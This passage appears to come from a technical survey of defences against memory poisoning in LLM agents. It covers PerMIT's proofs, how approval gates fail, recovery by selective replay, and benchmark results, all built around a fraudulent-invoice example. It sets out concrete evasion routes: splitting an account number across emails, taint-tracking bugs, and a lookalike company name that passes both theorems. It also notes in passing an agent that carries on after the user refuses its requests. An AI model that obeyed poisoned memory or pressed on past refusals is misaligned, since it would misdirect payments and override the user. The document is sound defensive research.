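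Mistakes about influence also matter most at that first step. The software can read the account number exactly from the tool call, but it must also identify which memory the model got it from. If the fraudster puts half the number in one email and half in another, a search for the whole number finds neither note, and the rule allows the payment. One of Louck's supporting studies relied on text matching that an attacker could evade in this way. Louck proposes tracking each value through the whole system with unforgeable tokens, but has not built this and acknowledges that a model could still assemble a value from fragments in its context.

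TMA-NM also doesn't prevent biased answers, because it protects only consequential actions. Suppose the clerk asks for Harlow's account number, and the agent gives the one ending in 9999 and mentions that it came from an email. If the clerk overlooks the warning and types that number into a payment request, the money can go to the fraudster without breaking any of the software's rules, because the number now comes from the user and has full authority.

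## Proofs for an agent that sees untrusted memory only after approval

TMA-NM lets an agent read an untrusted note but restricts what the agent may do with it. PerMIT, a memory system by Jiang and colleagues, hides the note from the agent until someone approves it, so the fraudster's email can't persuade the agent before then. PerMIT's bound for shared memory depends on how many identities an attacker controls, but its two theorems for a single user hold no matter how many poisoned entries the attacker plants.

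### Two models and a gate

PerMIT divides the work between two language models. The protected model receives the clerk's requests, makes plans and calls tools. The other model, called the reader, searches untrusted memory and can't call tools. CaMeL has a similar division, but its first model writes a program from the clerk's request. PerMIT's protected model instead chooses one step at a time and can change its plan when it receives approved information.

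Ordinary software sits between the two models and labels each entry by its source. Text the clerk types is trusted, while text the clerk pastes and anything a tool returns, including error messages, are untrusted. The protected model gets a handle in place of each untrusted entry. A handle is a name, such as h₃, that the model can pass to a tool without seeing the entry itself. Before the tool runs, the software looks up the value behind the handle and shows it at the gate, a screen with the exact value, its source and the clerk's original instruction. A person, a language model or both can then accept or reject the value.

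Suppose the fraudster's email about Harlow Paper is in the inbox when the agent checks it in the first week. The software stores the emails as untrusted and sends the protected model only an acknowledgement. The table shows how the seven memory operations could then work, up to the payment in the fourth week.

| Operation | In the invoice case | What the protected model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Crystallize | The reader summarises news about suppliers, and the software stores the summary as untrusted | A handle |
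| Write | The protected model stores its own note that it has checked the inbox | An acknowledgement |
| Recall | The protected model asks for a stored entry by its identifier | The text of a trusted entry, or a handle for anything else |
| Fill | The reader searches untrusted memory for Harlow's account number | A handle, even if the reader found nothing |
| Display | The software shows the summary to the clerk without asking for a decision | An acknowledgement |
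| Confirm | The protected model passes the handle to the payment tool, and the gate shows the number ending in 9999 | "Accept" or "reject" |
| Evict | The protected model deletes an entry | An acknowledgement, even if the entry never existed |

If the clerk accepts the number, the software makes the payment and stores a readable copy of the number, approved for the payment tool only. The email itself stays untrusted. The protected model can use the copy for later payments without asking again. If the clerk rejects the number, the software doesn't make the payment and the model never sees the number.

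The payment tool is on a list of sensitive tools. When the protected model writes out an argument for such a tool, the argument must exactly match something the clerk typed or something already approved for that tool. A handle always goes to the gate, even if the value behind it is already approved, because otherwise hidden text would affect whether the gate appeared.

The replies are uniform for the same reason. If a search could report that it found nothing, an attacker could influence the agent's plan by choosing whether to mention Harlow. The software therefore returns the same handle whether the search succeeds, finds nothing or crashes. It numbers handles by counting the protected model's own operations, so the model can't infer from the numbers how many emails arrived. If the model passes an empty handle to the payment tool, the clerk sees a "no value" screen and the model gets an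 ordinary rejection. One drawback is that the payment tool can't report directly to the model whether a payment succeeded, because that message is untrusted too.

### Action Integrity

The first theorem is about the values that reach sensitive tools. For every call t(v₁, …, vₙ) to a sensitive tool t, in every possible run of the system, each argument vᵢ satisfies

vᵢ ∈ Typed or (vᵢ, t) ∈ Approved.

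Typed is the set of exact values the clerk has typed so far. Approved is the set of (value, tool) pairs the clerk has accepted, including any accepted for this call. For the invoice agent, the theorem means that no account number reaches the payment tool unless the clerk typed it or accepted that exact number for payments.

The theorem has four assumptions:

- **A1:** An entry's label depends on the channel it came through, never on its text.
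- **A2:** Nobody can alter a stored entry's text or label. Trust increases only when an approval creates a new copy.
- **A3:** The gate shows exactly the value the tool will receive. It also keeps facts the software has verified separate from claims in the source, such as a sender's name.
- **A4:** A person who accepts a value intends to authorise exactly that value for that tool.

The proof is by induction on the steps of a run. At the start, memory is empty and the agent has called no tools, so the condition holds. Jiang and colleagues then check that no operation can break it. New tool output is untrusted and authorises nothing. The protected model can read its own notes, but a note doesn't authorise a sensitive call. A pair enters Approved only when the clerk accepts a value at the gate, and by A3 that pair contains the value shown on the screen. Every argument in a sensitive call must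 therefore be something the clerk typed, something the clerk approved earlier for that tool, or a handle whose value the clerk has just accepted. Since no step breaks the condition, it holds for runs of any length, even if the attacker controls the reader.

Without A4, the proof still shows that the clerk accepted the number, but not that the clerk meant to authorise it.

### Reasoning Integrity

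Action Integrity doesn't restrict how the agent decides to call a tool. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler design, in which the agent can read untrusted text and the software asks for approval only if a tool's argument comes from that text. Suppose the clerk tells this agent to check Harlow's latest message and fetch Harlow's payment history if the message concerns an overdue invoice. If the attacker writes in that message that an invoice is overdue, the agent fetches the history, and if the attacker writes that everything is settled, it doesn't. No approval screen appears in either case, because the tool's only argument is the name the clerk typed. Both runs satisfy Action Integrity, even though the attacker decided whether the agent used a sensitive tool.

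The first run alone can't show whether the message caused the agent to fetch the history, because the agent might have fetched it regardless of the message. Finding out requires a second run with a different message, so Reasoning Integrity compares two runs, as noninterference does.

Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be two runs with the same number of steps. They start with the same trusted memory and history, and they have the same typed input and the same random choices. The emails, tool results, untrusted memory and reader's output may differ in any way. Let DT(ρ) be the display transcript, a complete record of what the software showed the clerk and what the clerk decided. Let B(ρ) be the protected model's behaviour, which consists of its operations, its tool calls and the replies it received. The theorem is

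DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⇒ B(ρ₁) = B(ρ₂).

If the clerk saw the same things and made the same decisions in both runs, the agent behaved the same way in both, even if the hidden text differed.

The theorem needs the condition on the left because approved information is supposed to affect the agent. If the clerk accepts one account number in the first run and a different one in the second, the payments should differ. Strict noninterference would require equal behaviour even then, so the agent couldn't use anything it learned from an email.

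The transcript also has to include rejections. Suppose in one run the clerk rejects a number and then accepts it when the agent asks again, while in the other run the clerk accepts it the first time. A list of accepted values would be the same for both runs, although the agent behaved differently after the first request. The transcript must also include previews of search results, since an attacker can influence their content.

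The theorem also implies that if two such runs differ in what the agent does, they differ in something the clerk saw or decided. An investigator can therefore find the attacker's influence in the log, even if the clerk didn't notice it at the time.

Reasoning Integrity depends on A1 to A3 but not A4, because it holds whether or not the approvals are wise. It also depends on A6, the assumption that the clerk types the same things in both runs. Neither theorem uses A5, which concerns approving summaries. A6 is an idealisation, because what people read affects what they type. If the software displays the fraudster's number and the clerk copies it into a request, the number becomes trusted without going through the gate.

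The proof shows that the two runs can never separate:

1. Suppose they have matched so far. The protected model's next choice depends only on what it has received and on the random choices. Both are the same, so it chooses the same operation in each run.
2. If that operation shows the clerk nothing, the reply is a fixed message, a handle with the same number or text from trusted memory. Each is the same in both runs.
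3. If the operation does show something, the software adds it to the transcript. Entries are never removed from a transcript, and the two complete transcripts are equal, so the clerk must have seen the same value and made the same decision. The reply and any approved copy therefore match as well.
4. The runs still match after this step, and the argument repeats.

Suppose the email gives an account number ending in 9999 in one run and 4444 in the other. The protected model receives h₃ and calls the payment tool in both runs. The runs first differ at the gate, where the transcripts differ too.

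### Why proofs about single runs are not enough

TMA-NM's proof is about single runs. It establishes that untrusted memory can't authorise a consequential action in any run without trusted confirmation. Louck specifies that the machine-checked guarantee is about this memory-authority property, and Jiang and colleagues point out that it doesn't establish Reasoning Integrity.

The payment history example shows why. An agent that always fetches the history and an agent that never fetches it both satisfy Reasoning Integrity, because both ignore the message. A rule about single runs that permits both agents must permit each of their runs, including one in which the message says "overdue" and the agent fetches the history, and one in which it says "settled" and the agent doesn't. An agent that obeys the message has exactly these runs, so the rule permits it too. A stricter rule, such as a ban on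 fetching the history, would exclude that agent, but it would also exclude the harmless agent that always fetches.

This limit applies to what TMA-NM's proof states, but model checking can do more. Jiang and colleagues note that a checker can treat two copies of a system as one larger system and test a rule about the pair. Someone would still have to build that model for TMA-NM and prove the result separately.

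*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a benchmark for memory attacks on an email assistant, includes a proof with "non-interference" in its title, but the property it proves is about single runs. The proof covers a policy that taints any memory the agent writes after reading outside email. It shows that no sequence of attacker emails can cause the agent to send anything in a session that has retrieved tainted memory. Anyone can check whether a session satisfies this property by looking at that session alone. But an attacker can still affect what the agent does, because an email that gets into memory can block the next legitimate message, which would otherwise have been sent. The policy holds both with and without the attacker's email, even though the email changes the outcome.

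### What Lean checks and what remains on paper

Jiang and colleagues checked the core of both theorems in Lean 4, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its logical rules. They wrote a working model of the memory interface in Lean and proved the theorems for any strategy the protected model might follow, any attacker and any number of steps. TMA-NM's automated check, by contrast, covered only a small model. While working in Lean, they also found and corrected mistakes in PerMIT's written specification. They offer the Lean files on request and plan to release them with the code.

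Several parts rest on written proofs alone:

- **Batches:** Lean checks the approval screen for a batch of values by itself, but not as part of a complete run.
- **Cancelled calls:** If the clerk accepts one argument and rejects another, the call stops but the first approval remains. The proof that this is safe is on paper.
- **Starting points:** The Lean proof of Reasoning Integrity starts from fresh sessions. The extension to two runs already in progress is on paper.
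- **Reactive users:** In Lean, a list fixed in advance supplies the user's decisions. A written argument shows that this also covers users who react to what they see.
- **Shared memory:** Lean checks none of the bounds for communities of users.

Neither kind of proof shows that a deployed product behaves like the formal model. The product might label pasted text as typed, or its developer might leave a payment tool off the list of sensitive tools. PerMIT lets the protected model pass text it has composed to tools not on that list without approval, so the omission would remove the protection.

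The policy in *Trojan Hippo Bench* is a real example. When Jiang and colleagues ran the benchmark's own code with the model GLM-5, attacks got past the policy in 2 of 20 cases on each of two memory designs. They found that the email search tool recorded the taint in one part of the program, while the check on outgoing mail read another. The logs don't show whether poisoned memory triggered those messages. This doesn't invalidate the policy's proof, which assumes that the software tracks taint correctly.

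### What an approval leaves open

PerMIT reduces every attack in its threat model to a decision at the gate, so its protection depends on how good that decision is. If the fraudster writes from Harlow's real mailbox, the screen can look the same as it would for a genuine change of bank. In that case, a person or model that decides from the screen alone can do no better than a content filter.

In the benchmark tests by Jiang and colleagues, no attacks succeeded when a language model decided what the gate accepted. This is weak evidence about the model's judgement, because at most 10% of attacks succeeded even when the gate accepted everything.

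Even a correct approval can allow too much. It lets a particular tool use a value for any purpose, at any later date, in any position in the call and with any other arguments. If the clerk approves Harlow's genuine account number in January and Harlow closes the account in June, the approval is still valid in July. Values the clerk types are valid for every sensitive tool, not just one.

The agent can also combine values that were approved separately. Suppose the clerk pays ten emailed invoices and approves a different account number and a different amount for each. The agent can now pair any of the ten accounts with any of the ten amounts. That makes 100 possible payments, 90 of which the clerk has never seen. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that PerMIT doesn't check such combinations. They suggest that a person or an agent could review related memories together before approving them, but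 they have not tested this.

Approving a value can also allow it to leak. Once the clerk has approved a value for any purpose, the protected model can read it and include it in a web search or a call to another tool that isn't on the sensitive list. An optional setting prevents this by requiring approval for each tool.

Action Integrity also doesn't guarantee that the decision to call a tool was authorised. For a sensitive tool that takes no arguments, such as one that cancels all scheduled payments, the theorem holds trivially because there are no values to check.

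Neither theorem covers timing. The protected model has no clock, but an outside observer might learn something from how long the agent takes. Reasoning Integrity compares runs with equal numbers of steps, so it doesn't cover an attack that makes the agent stall until an invoice is overdue.

### A fraudulent payment that satisfies both theorems

Suppose the fraudster registers a company called Northgate, which is also the name of Harlow Paper's parent company. In March, the fraudster's Northgate sells the clerk's company printer ink and emails an invoice for £40. The ink has arrived, so the clerk asks the agent to pay. The gate shows the account number ending in 9999, and the clerk correctly accepts it. The protected model can now read the number, and it records in a note that this is Northgate's account.

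In April, the clerk asks the agent to pay Northgate, meaning the parent company, for a delivery of Harlow's paper and enters £8,000 as the amount. The protected model retrieves its note and calls the payment tool with the number ending in 9999. No approval screen appears, and the fraudster receives the money.

Action Integrity holds because the clerk typed the amount and had approved that exact account number for that tool. Reasoning Integrity also holds, because the protected model would have made the same payment in any run with the same screens, decisions and typed requests. No hidden text influenced the payment, and every step is in the log.

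One could object that the clerk meant to approve only one £40 payment, not the account for all future payments. If so, A4 was false in March, and the guarantee of Action Integrity never applied. But most clerks who approve a payment probably mean only that payment, so A4 may often be false in ordinary use.

Each approval in TMA-NM covers a single use of one account number and one amount. The software would have held the £8,000 payment and asked again, provided that it traced the number in the note to the email. But the clerk has to answer more questions than with PerMIT, which asks at most once for each value and tool that the clerk accepts, as long as the approved copy remains in memory.

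### How reliably people review requests

Asking users for approval more often can make each approval less reliable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents that work on users' files, found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request was uninformative, such as a routine-looking command that ran a script whose contents the user couldn't see. Some reports fall into both groups. The analysis shows how review fails, but it covers reports rather than a sample of all approvals, so it doesn't give an error rate for people who read each request.

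PerMIT's gate deals with part of the second problem by showing the clerk the exact value, but a clerk can read an account number correctly and still not know whose it is. The gate does little about automatic approval, because Action Integrity, apart from A4, still formally holds when the clerk accepts everything.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. It suggests stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse, which would include most bank transfers. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on using another approach.

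PerMIT doesn't rule out such persistence. An attacker can't secretly direct the protected model to keep asking, but the protected model may do so on its own, and the formal model doesn't limit how often it can present a rejected value. If a tired clerk had a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a number on each request, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance in 20 requests would be about 64%.

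Researchers can measure how often A4 fails by asking people about their decisions afterwards. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used 18 agent actions, 11 that the task required and 7 that went too far. At the end, participants marked each action the agent had carried out as fine, unwanted or uncertain. If someone approves an action and later marks it as unwanted, the approval probably didn't match what they intended.

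*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is about harmful combinations of actions. In its experiment, 80 volunteers each made 12 approval decisions using one of four interfaces. Two of the interfaces showed the same facts, but one listed earlier events by time and the other organised them by their cumulative consequences. This design can separate the effect of a clearer layout from the effect of more information. However, a clearer layout alone would not have helped the clerk with the £8,000 payment to Northgate, because PerMIT never requested approval.

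## Guarantees about recovery after poisoning

Suppose the company discovers in the fourth week that it has paid a fraudster instead of Harlow Paper. Deleting the false note may not be enough, because the agent may have copied the account number into a summary or a payment routine. Even an agent with a sound proof can have its memory poisoned if a clerk approves the wrong number, and the memory stays wrong until someone repairs it. A threat model for persistent memory should therefore cover what happens after an attack succeeds.

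By mid-2026, few researchers had studied guarantees about recovery after memory poisoning. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent state, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, all from 2025 or later. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

### What recovery could guarantee

Let R be the set of bad inputs, such as the fraudster's email, and let D(R) be everything the agent derived from them, directly or through other entries. Let M be the memory when someone discovers the attack and M′ the memory after repair. There are at least three possible guarantees:

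- **Completeness:** M′ contains nothing from D(R).
- **Preservation:** every entry in M that is not in D(R) is also in M′.
- **Restoration:** M′ is the memory that would have existed if the inputs in R had never arrived.

Wiping the store satisfies completeness, and doing nothing satisfies preservation. Deleting exactly D(R) satisfies both. But if the false account number overwrote Harlow's genuine one, deletion doesn't recover the genuine number, which only restoration requires.

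Restoration, like noninterference, compares the actual memory with the memory from a run without the attacker. But noninterference must hold at all times and for any input an attacker might control, whereas restoration applies only after the attack and only to inputs that someone has identified as bad. Under restoration, the agent can therefore still learn from Harlow's genuine emails.

A test can also score partial success. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, reports a test with 30 poisoned entries and the score

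RC = H(ER, UR) × RR.

ER measures how much poison the repair removed, UR how much usefulness survived, and RR how well the repair kept the poison from coming back. H is the harmonic mean of ER and UR. It is zero if either is zero, so wiping the store and doing nothing both score zero. The best of seven procedures deleted entries that came from untrusted sources and scored 0.64. A procedure that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, because the poison consisted of plausible false facts.

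### Repairing databases and computers

Database researchers studied a similar problem with transactions, which are groups of changes that a database makes permanent together. Around 2000, Ammann, Jajodia and Liu worked on removing a malicious transaction after genuine ones had used its results. In the basic method, a genuine transaction counts as affected if it read a value written by the malicious transaction or by another affected one. The database undoes the malicious and affected transactions and keeps the rest.

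Rewriting the history can save more legitimate changes than the basic method. Suppose an account holds £200, a fraudster adds a false credit of £100, and a customer then deposits £50. The deposit read the false balance, so the basic method undoes it. But additions give the same total in any order, so the database can move the deposit ahead of the false credit and undo only the credit, leaving £250. No such rule holds for summaries written by a language model, because what the model writes can depend on everything in its context.

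Retro, which Kim, Wang and colleagues presented in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (2010), repairs a whole Linux computer after an attack. During normal use, it takes snapshots of files and records what each program reads and writes. After an attack, an administrator identifies the first bad action. Retro restores the files that this action changed, replaces the action with one that does nothing, and reruns, in order, the later actions whose inputs have changed.

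For example, an attacker adds an account to the password file, the administrator later adds one for Alice, and Alice logs in. Retro restores the file and reruns the command that added Alice. It then checks the entry Alice's login depended on and, because that entry is the same as before, doesn't rerun the rest of the login. In one test, this kind of check reduced the programs, functions and files that needed repair from 724 to 7.

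Retro recovered from all ten attacks in the tests. Six recoveries needed no human help, two needed someone to confirm that a login was the attacker's, and two needed users to redo work by hand. Retro's recording slowed the computer by 35% to 127% and produced 4 to 150 gigabytes of logs a day.

The method works only if someone finds the first bad action while the logs still exist and the attacker has not altered them. Kim and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows about Retro could stay inactive until the logs expire. An agent's threat model should therefore state how long the logs last. If a poisoned note can lie dormant for 90 days, a 30-day log may no longer show where it came from.

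### Revocation and replay in an agent's memory

Uyar, in *Selective Revocation and Replay*, applies a similar method to agents. Every stored object lists its parents, the objects it came from. Once someone has identified the bad inputs, or roots, the software does the following:

1. It finds every active memory entry and summary descended from a root.
2. It revokes them, so they can no longer influence the agent.
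3. It reruns the steps that wrote them, using only clean inputs.
4. If it can't clean a step's inputs, it restores a checkpoint and replays everything after it.

In the invoice case, the company might have the following records when it discovers the fraud.

| Record | Made from | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| A: the fraudster's email about the account ending in 9999 | Outside source | Marked as bad |
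| B: Harlow's email moving deliveries to Tuesdays | Outside source | Kept |
| N0: "Harlow's account ends in 1111" | The clerk's message | Kept |
| N1: "Harlow's account ends in 9999" | A | Revoked |
| N2: "Harlow delivers on Tuesdays and its account ends in 9999" | N1 and B | Rewritten as "Harlow delivers on Tuesdays" |
| N3: "Pay Harlow on Wednesdays, to the account ending in 9999" | N2 and the clerk's request to pay the day after delivery | Rewritten as "Pay Harlow on Wednesdays" |
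| N4: "Keep the loading bay clear on Tuesdays" | B | Kept |
| P: a payment to the account ending in 9999 | N3 | Not undone |

The links from A lead to N1, N2, N3 and P. Deleting only N1 would leave the false number in N2 and N3. Deleting all three would remove it everywhere, but the agent would lose its record of when to pay Harlow. Selective replay rewrites N2 from B alone, then rewrites N3 from the new N2 and the clerk's request. A full rollback to the day before A arrived would also rerun the step that wrote N4, which the attack never touched.

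Uyar gives a proof sketch that the repaired memory doesn't depend on the revoked roots. It has four assumptions:

- All influence between sessions passes through stored objects that the software tracks.
- The record of parents is complete.
- The list of roots includes every bad one.
- Rerunning a step with the same inputs gives the same output.

Under these assumptions, revocation cuts every path from the roots to active memory, and the replayed steps receive only clean inputs. This establishes completeness but not preservation, since an empty store would also be independent of the roots.

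The assumption about roots is the most demanding. Uyar's method doesn't detect attacks, and the tests supplied the right root, usually a single malicious file. If the fraudster sent two emails and the company finds only one, the notes derived from the other remain. The company could mark every email from that month as bad, but the agent would lose Harlow's delivery day too. If the clerk copied the false number from the screen into a request, that request is also a separate root, and the log doesn't link it to the email.

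### What the tests found

Uyar combined eight chains of tasks with two memory designs and two kinds of attack, giving 32 poisoned histories. On each history, Uyar ran five methods (no recovery, deleting the root, a full reset, rollback and selective replay) and a version of selective replay that only revokes, for 192 runs in all. The agent encountered the attack in the first session and did ordinary work in the second. After the repair, the third session tested whether the attack still worked, and the fourth tested whether the agent remembered a legitimate fact.

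The table gives the results for explicit attacks. The stealthier attacks had little lasting effect even without a repair, so they provide little evidence about recovery.

| Method | Attack still works | Legitimate facts kept | Model calls, separate entries | Model calls, running summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 100% | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Deleting the root, full reset or revoking only | 0% | 0% | 8 | 8 |
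| Rollback | 0% | 75% | 17 | 17 |
| Selective replay | 0% | 75% | 9 | 17 |

"No recovery" used eight calls, so selective replay seems to have added about one call and rollback about nine. When the agent kept a running summary, selective replay no longer saved any calls, because the software fell back to rollback every time.

These runs used fixed rules instead of a language model, so they show that the mechanism works as designed but not how a real model would behave. Uyar also ran two of the task chains three times each on qwen2.5:14b. The attack worked in all six runs without recovery and in none with selective replay, and the agent kept the legitimate fact every time. In one chain, a malicious file had told the agent to consult a restricted document about travel expenses. After the software revoked four entries and reran two writing steps, the agent used the public policy again. Six runs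 is a small sample, and Uyar had chosen the settings where the method was strongest.

### Summaries that mix sources

A repair method needs a rule for entries that have both good and bad sources. The method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps such an entry if at least one trusted source supports it, without checking that the source supports all of it. Under this rule, N2 would survive with the false account number in it, because Harlow's genuine email supports the part about Tuesdays. In the paper's main test, 141 of 143 derived memories passed the check, and the software quarantined none. Memory repair therefore consisted mostly of deleting the entries already known to be bad and rerunning the steps that had produced them.

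Of the 150 cases in this test, 42 involved poisoned entries and the others involved stale, misattributed or badly summarised ones. Wang and colleagues counted a case as recovered if the agent's new answer was correct, then asked the same question again in a fresh session with the repaired memory. The last column of the table gives the share of cases recovered multiplied by the share of those that stayed correct.

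| Method | Recovered | Failed again | Model calls | Recovered and stayed correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective replay | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 | 63% |
| A language model decides what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 | 68% |
| Selective method's deletions, but nearly every step replayed | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 | 78% |

Selective replay initially recovers the most cases, but permanently recovers the fewest. Repeat failures were concentrated in stale entries, where 78% of the recovered cases failed again. A single correct answer after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the memory is sound.

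How the agent writes summaries also affects how much memory a repair erases. Lin and colleagues report a test of LinEra, a system that records every source the model could see when it wrote an entry. Forgetting 1% of conversation turns erased 73.0% of derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it summarised four turns at a time. Before any rewriting, the score for answering questions from memory fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole-session summaries and from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn summaries. This evidence suggests that summarising a few turns at a time is better for an agent that may need repair.

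### Chance, copies and payments

Rerunning a step may not reproduce what the agent would have written, a problem that even ordinary software has. After Retro removed the attacker's account, rerunning the command that added Alice would have given her a different user number, so Kim and colleagues changed the command to try her original number first. A language model's output can also vary between runs, so restoration, like noninterference, has to compare probabilities. Each possible repaired memory should be as likely as it would have been without the attack. Uyar's proof sketch avoids this problem by assuming that replay is deterministic.

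Copies that leave the agent are harder to find. If the agent sends N2 to a colleague's agent, revoking it in one store leaves the other copy active. In *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*, Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich extend Retro to track dependencies across machines, so that it can handle attacks that spread between them. Agents would need similar shared records, which a company is unlikely to have for an outside supplier's agent.

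Repairing the agent's memory does not return money it has already sent. Retro handles outside effects with compensating actions, such as emailing a user the difference between what a command displayed and what it should have displayed. For a bank transfer, the equivalent is asking the bank to recall the payment, which may not be possible. Recovery can also cause new losses. *Always-On Agents* warns that after a rollback, an agent may repeat requests it had already completed, or regain permissions it had already used up. The invoice agent could pay a genuine bill twice, or reuse an approval that the clerk meant for one payment. To prevent this, the software has to keep the record of completed payments and used approvals outside the state it rolls back, and return the recorded result instead of repeating the request.

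### Verifiable Memory Governance

In their survey, first published in April 2026 and expanded in November, Lin and colleagues call the last phase of a memory's life Forget and Rollback. It includes removing bad entries, restoring an earlier state and checking whether the removal worked. The main danger is incomplete removal, because one entry can leave traces in logs, summaries, search indexes and shared stores. They cite a study of agents that learn new skills from earlier ones. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, and removing all their descendants recovered more but not all of it.

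They propose five requirements, which they call Verifiable Memory Governance:

- **Write authorization:** every entry has an authenticated source that had permission to write it.
- **Provenance visibility:** an auditor can trace every entry to its original sources.
- **Principal-scoped retrieval:** users and agents can retrieve only entries they have permission to see.
- **Rollbackability:** the system can return to earlier states that it has kept.
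- **Verified forgetting:** after a deletion, the chance of exposing the deleted content stays below a stated limit.

Each requirement has a formal definition. For rollbackability, let Mₜ be the memory now, Mₛ the memory at an earlier recovery point s, and L the part of memory in active use. The condition is

L(rollback(Mₜ, s)) = Pₜ(L(Mₛ)) for every recovery point s that the system keeps,

where Pₜ applies the deletions and access rules now in force. If the company has deleted the false note, an old snapshot therefore can't bring it back.

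This condition is weaker than restoration. A recovery that puts back the fraudster's note still satisfies the definition if the note was already in the snapshot and nobody has deleted it. A recovery that loses all the legitimate work done since the snapshot also satisfies it. Lin and colleagues recognise that returning to a snapshot is a different aim from repairing an attack while keeping later work.

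For verified forgetting, the definition is that for every deletion target X,

P(a probe exposes X after its deletion) ≤ ε.

The evaluator chooses the targets, the limit ε and the range of probes in advance. A test can only estimate this probability, and only for that range. Lin and colleagues also require the agent to do better on tasks that need memory than it would with memory switched off, which rules out meeting the limit by wiping all memory.

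The five requirements are definitions for designing and testing systems, not theorems that any system meets them. Proofs exist only for parts of the problem, and one of them concerns LinEra. According to Lin and colleagues, if LinEra's cryptography holds, once the software deletes a source, nobody can read the protected text of any entry recorded as derived from it, not even an attacker who later steals the store and the keys in use at that time. The guarantee doesn't cover a copy the software never recorded, such as an account number that the clerk wrote down.

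## How defences perform in tests, and what they cost in usefulness

A proof covers only a formal model, so a company choosing a defence for its invoice agent also needs to know how the finished software behaves. Tests can measure how often attacks still succeed and how much ordinary work the agent can still do. Both measurements matter equally, because the easiest way to stop memory poisoning is to turn off the agent's memory, which also makes the agent less useful.

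### Four defences on an email assistant

In *Trojan Hippo*, Das, Piet and colleagues tested four simple defences on their email assistant, whose attackers try to extract the user's personal details. For each topic, memory design and defence, an automated search refined the malicious email afresh, so the attacks could adapt to the defence. The defences were:

- **User messages only:** Memory stores what the user writes, but not the assistant's replies or the results of tools.
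- **No writes after email:** Once the agent has read the inbox, it stores nothing more in that session.
- **Short entries:** No entry may be longer than 80 characters.
- **Taint policy:** The agent can't send mail in a session that has read the inbox or retrieved an entry written after reading it. This is the policy with the "non-interference" proof.

The researchers also gave the agent seven kinds of harmless task, such as recalling something the user had said, or reading an email and sending a reply. They combined the seven success rates, u₁ to u₇, using both the ordinary average and the harmonic mean, 7/(1/u₁ + … + 1/u₇), which is zero if any rate is zero. If an agent always succeeds at six kinds of task and succeeds 10% of the time at the seventh, its ordinary average is 87% and its harmonic mean is 44%. If it never succeeds at the seventh, the ordinary average falls only to 86%, while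 the harmonic mean falls to zero.

The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first figure in each pair is the end-to-end attack success rate, and the second is the harmonic mean.

| Defence | List of saved notes | Mem0 | Vector search | Recent history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85%, 72% | 80%, 93% | 85%, 99% | 100%, 0% |
| User messages only | Not applicable | 10%, 50% | 5%, 70% | 5%, 0% |
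| No writes after email | 0%, 0% | 5%, 0% | 5%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Short entries | 85%, 48% | 20%, 64% | 30%, 88% | Not applicable |
| Taint policy | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

The taint policy stopped every attack, as its proof promised. It also stopped every task that involved both reading email and sending it. The ordinary average, between 51% and 71%, hides this because the agent could still do the other kinds of task. A similar rule for the invoice agent would block any payment the clerk requested after the agent had opened the invoice. (The zero for recent history says little about the defences, since that design already scored zero without one.)

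Storing only the user's messages did less damage to usefulness. With vector search, the loss was mostly in recalling the assistant's own earlier replies, where success fell from 95% to 25%. The attack still succeeded in one of 20 cases (5%), but the rate was the same for the assistant with no memory, so that attack may not have worked through memory.

### Utility as part of the security definition

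Jiang and colleagues ran the same benchmark on other models and included an agent with no memory. No attack on this agent succeeded with any of the four models in their main comparison, but the harmonic mean was also zero for all four. The agent satisfies any definition of security that requires only that attacks succeed with probability at most ε.

A better definition has two parts. Let s(a) be the success probability of attack a, and let uⱼ be the agent's success rate on harmless tasks of kind j. The defence must satisfy

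s(a) ≤ ε for every permitted attack a, and uⱼ ≥ bⱼ for every listed kind of task j.

The invoice company might require 99% for payments to confirmed accounts and 80% for recalling delivery days. Setting a minimum for each kind of task stops a vendor from sacrificing one kind to protect the average. It also removes the exception in Sharma's and Louck's impossibility theorems, because a gate that refuses everything no longer counts as a defence.

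Das and colleagues prefer an average weighted by how often a customer does each kind of task. This is a sensible way to choose between products, but it gives little weight to rare tasks, which can be essential. A company may change a supplier's bank details twice a year and still need the agent to get it right.

### Defences at four points in the process

*Defense Effectiveness Across Architectural Layers* (Leong, 2026) compared six defences on nine open models. Each model had 40 attack runs and 40 harmless runs with each defence, and the same number with no defence, for 5,040 runs in all. In the attack runs, the user asks the agent to save company rules from a document store where the attacker has planted a false rule. Three sessions later, the user asks for a project email, and the attack succeeds if the agent sends the attacker a copy.

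The agent stored the false rule in all 2,520 attack runs, which is unsurprising because the user had asked it to save rules. None of the defences acted at the write stage, so they differed only at later stages.

Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 88.6% of runs. Two filters on the user's messages made no difference, because the planted document never passed through them. Two filters on retrieved documents checked it, but neither flagged it in any of 360 runs. One was trained on only 60 examples and the other used a very small language model, so this doesn't show that a stronger filter would fail. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions reduced the success rate to 77.8%, but that figure includes a model that refused to send the email even without the rules. The rules protected only one other model.

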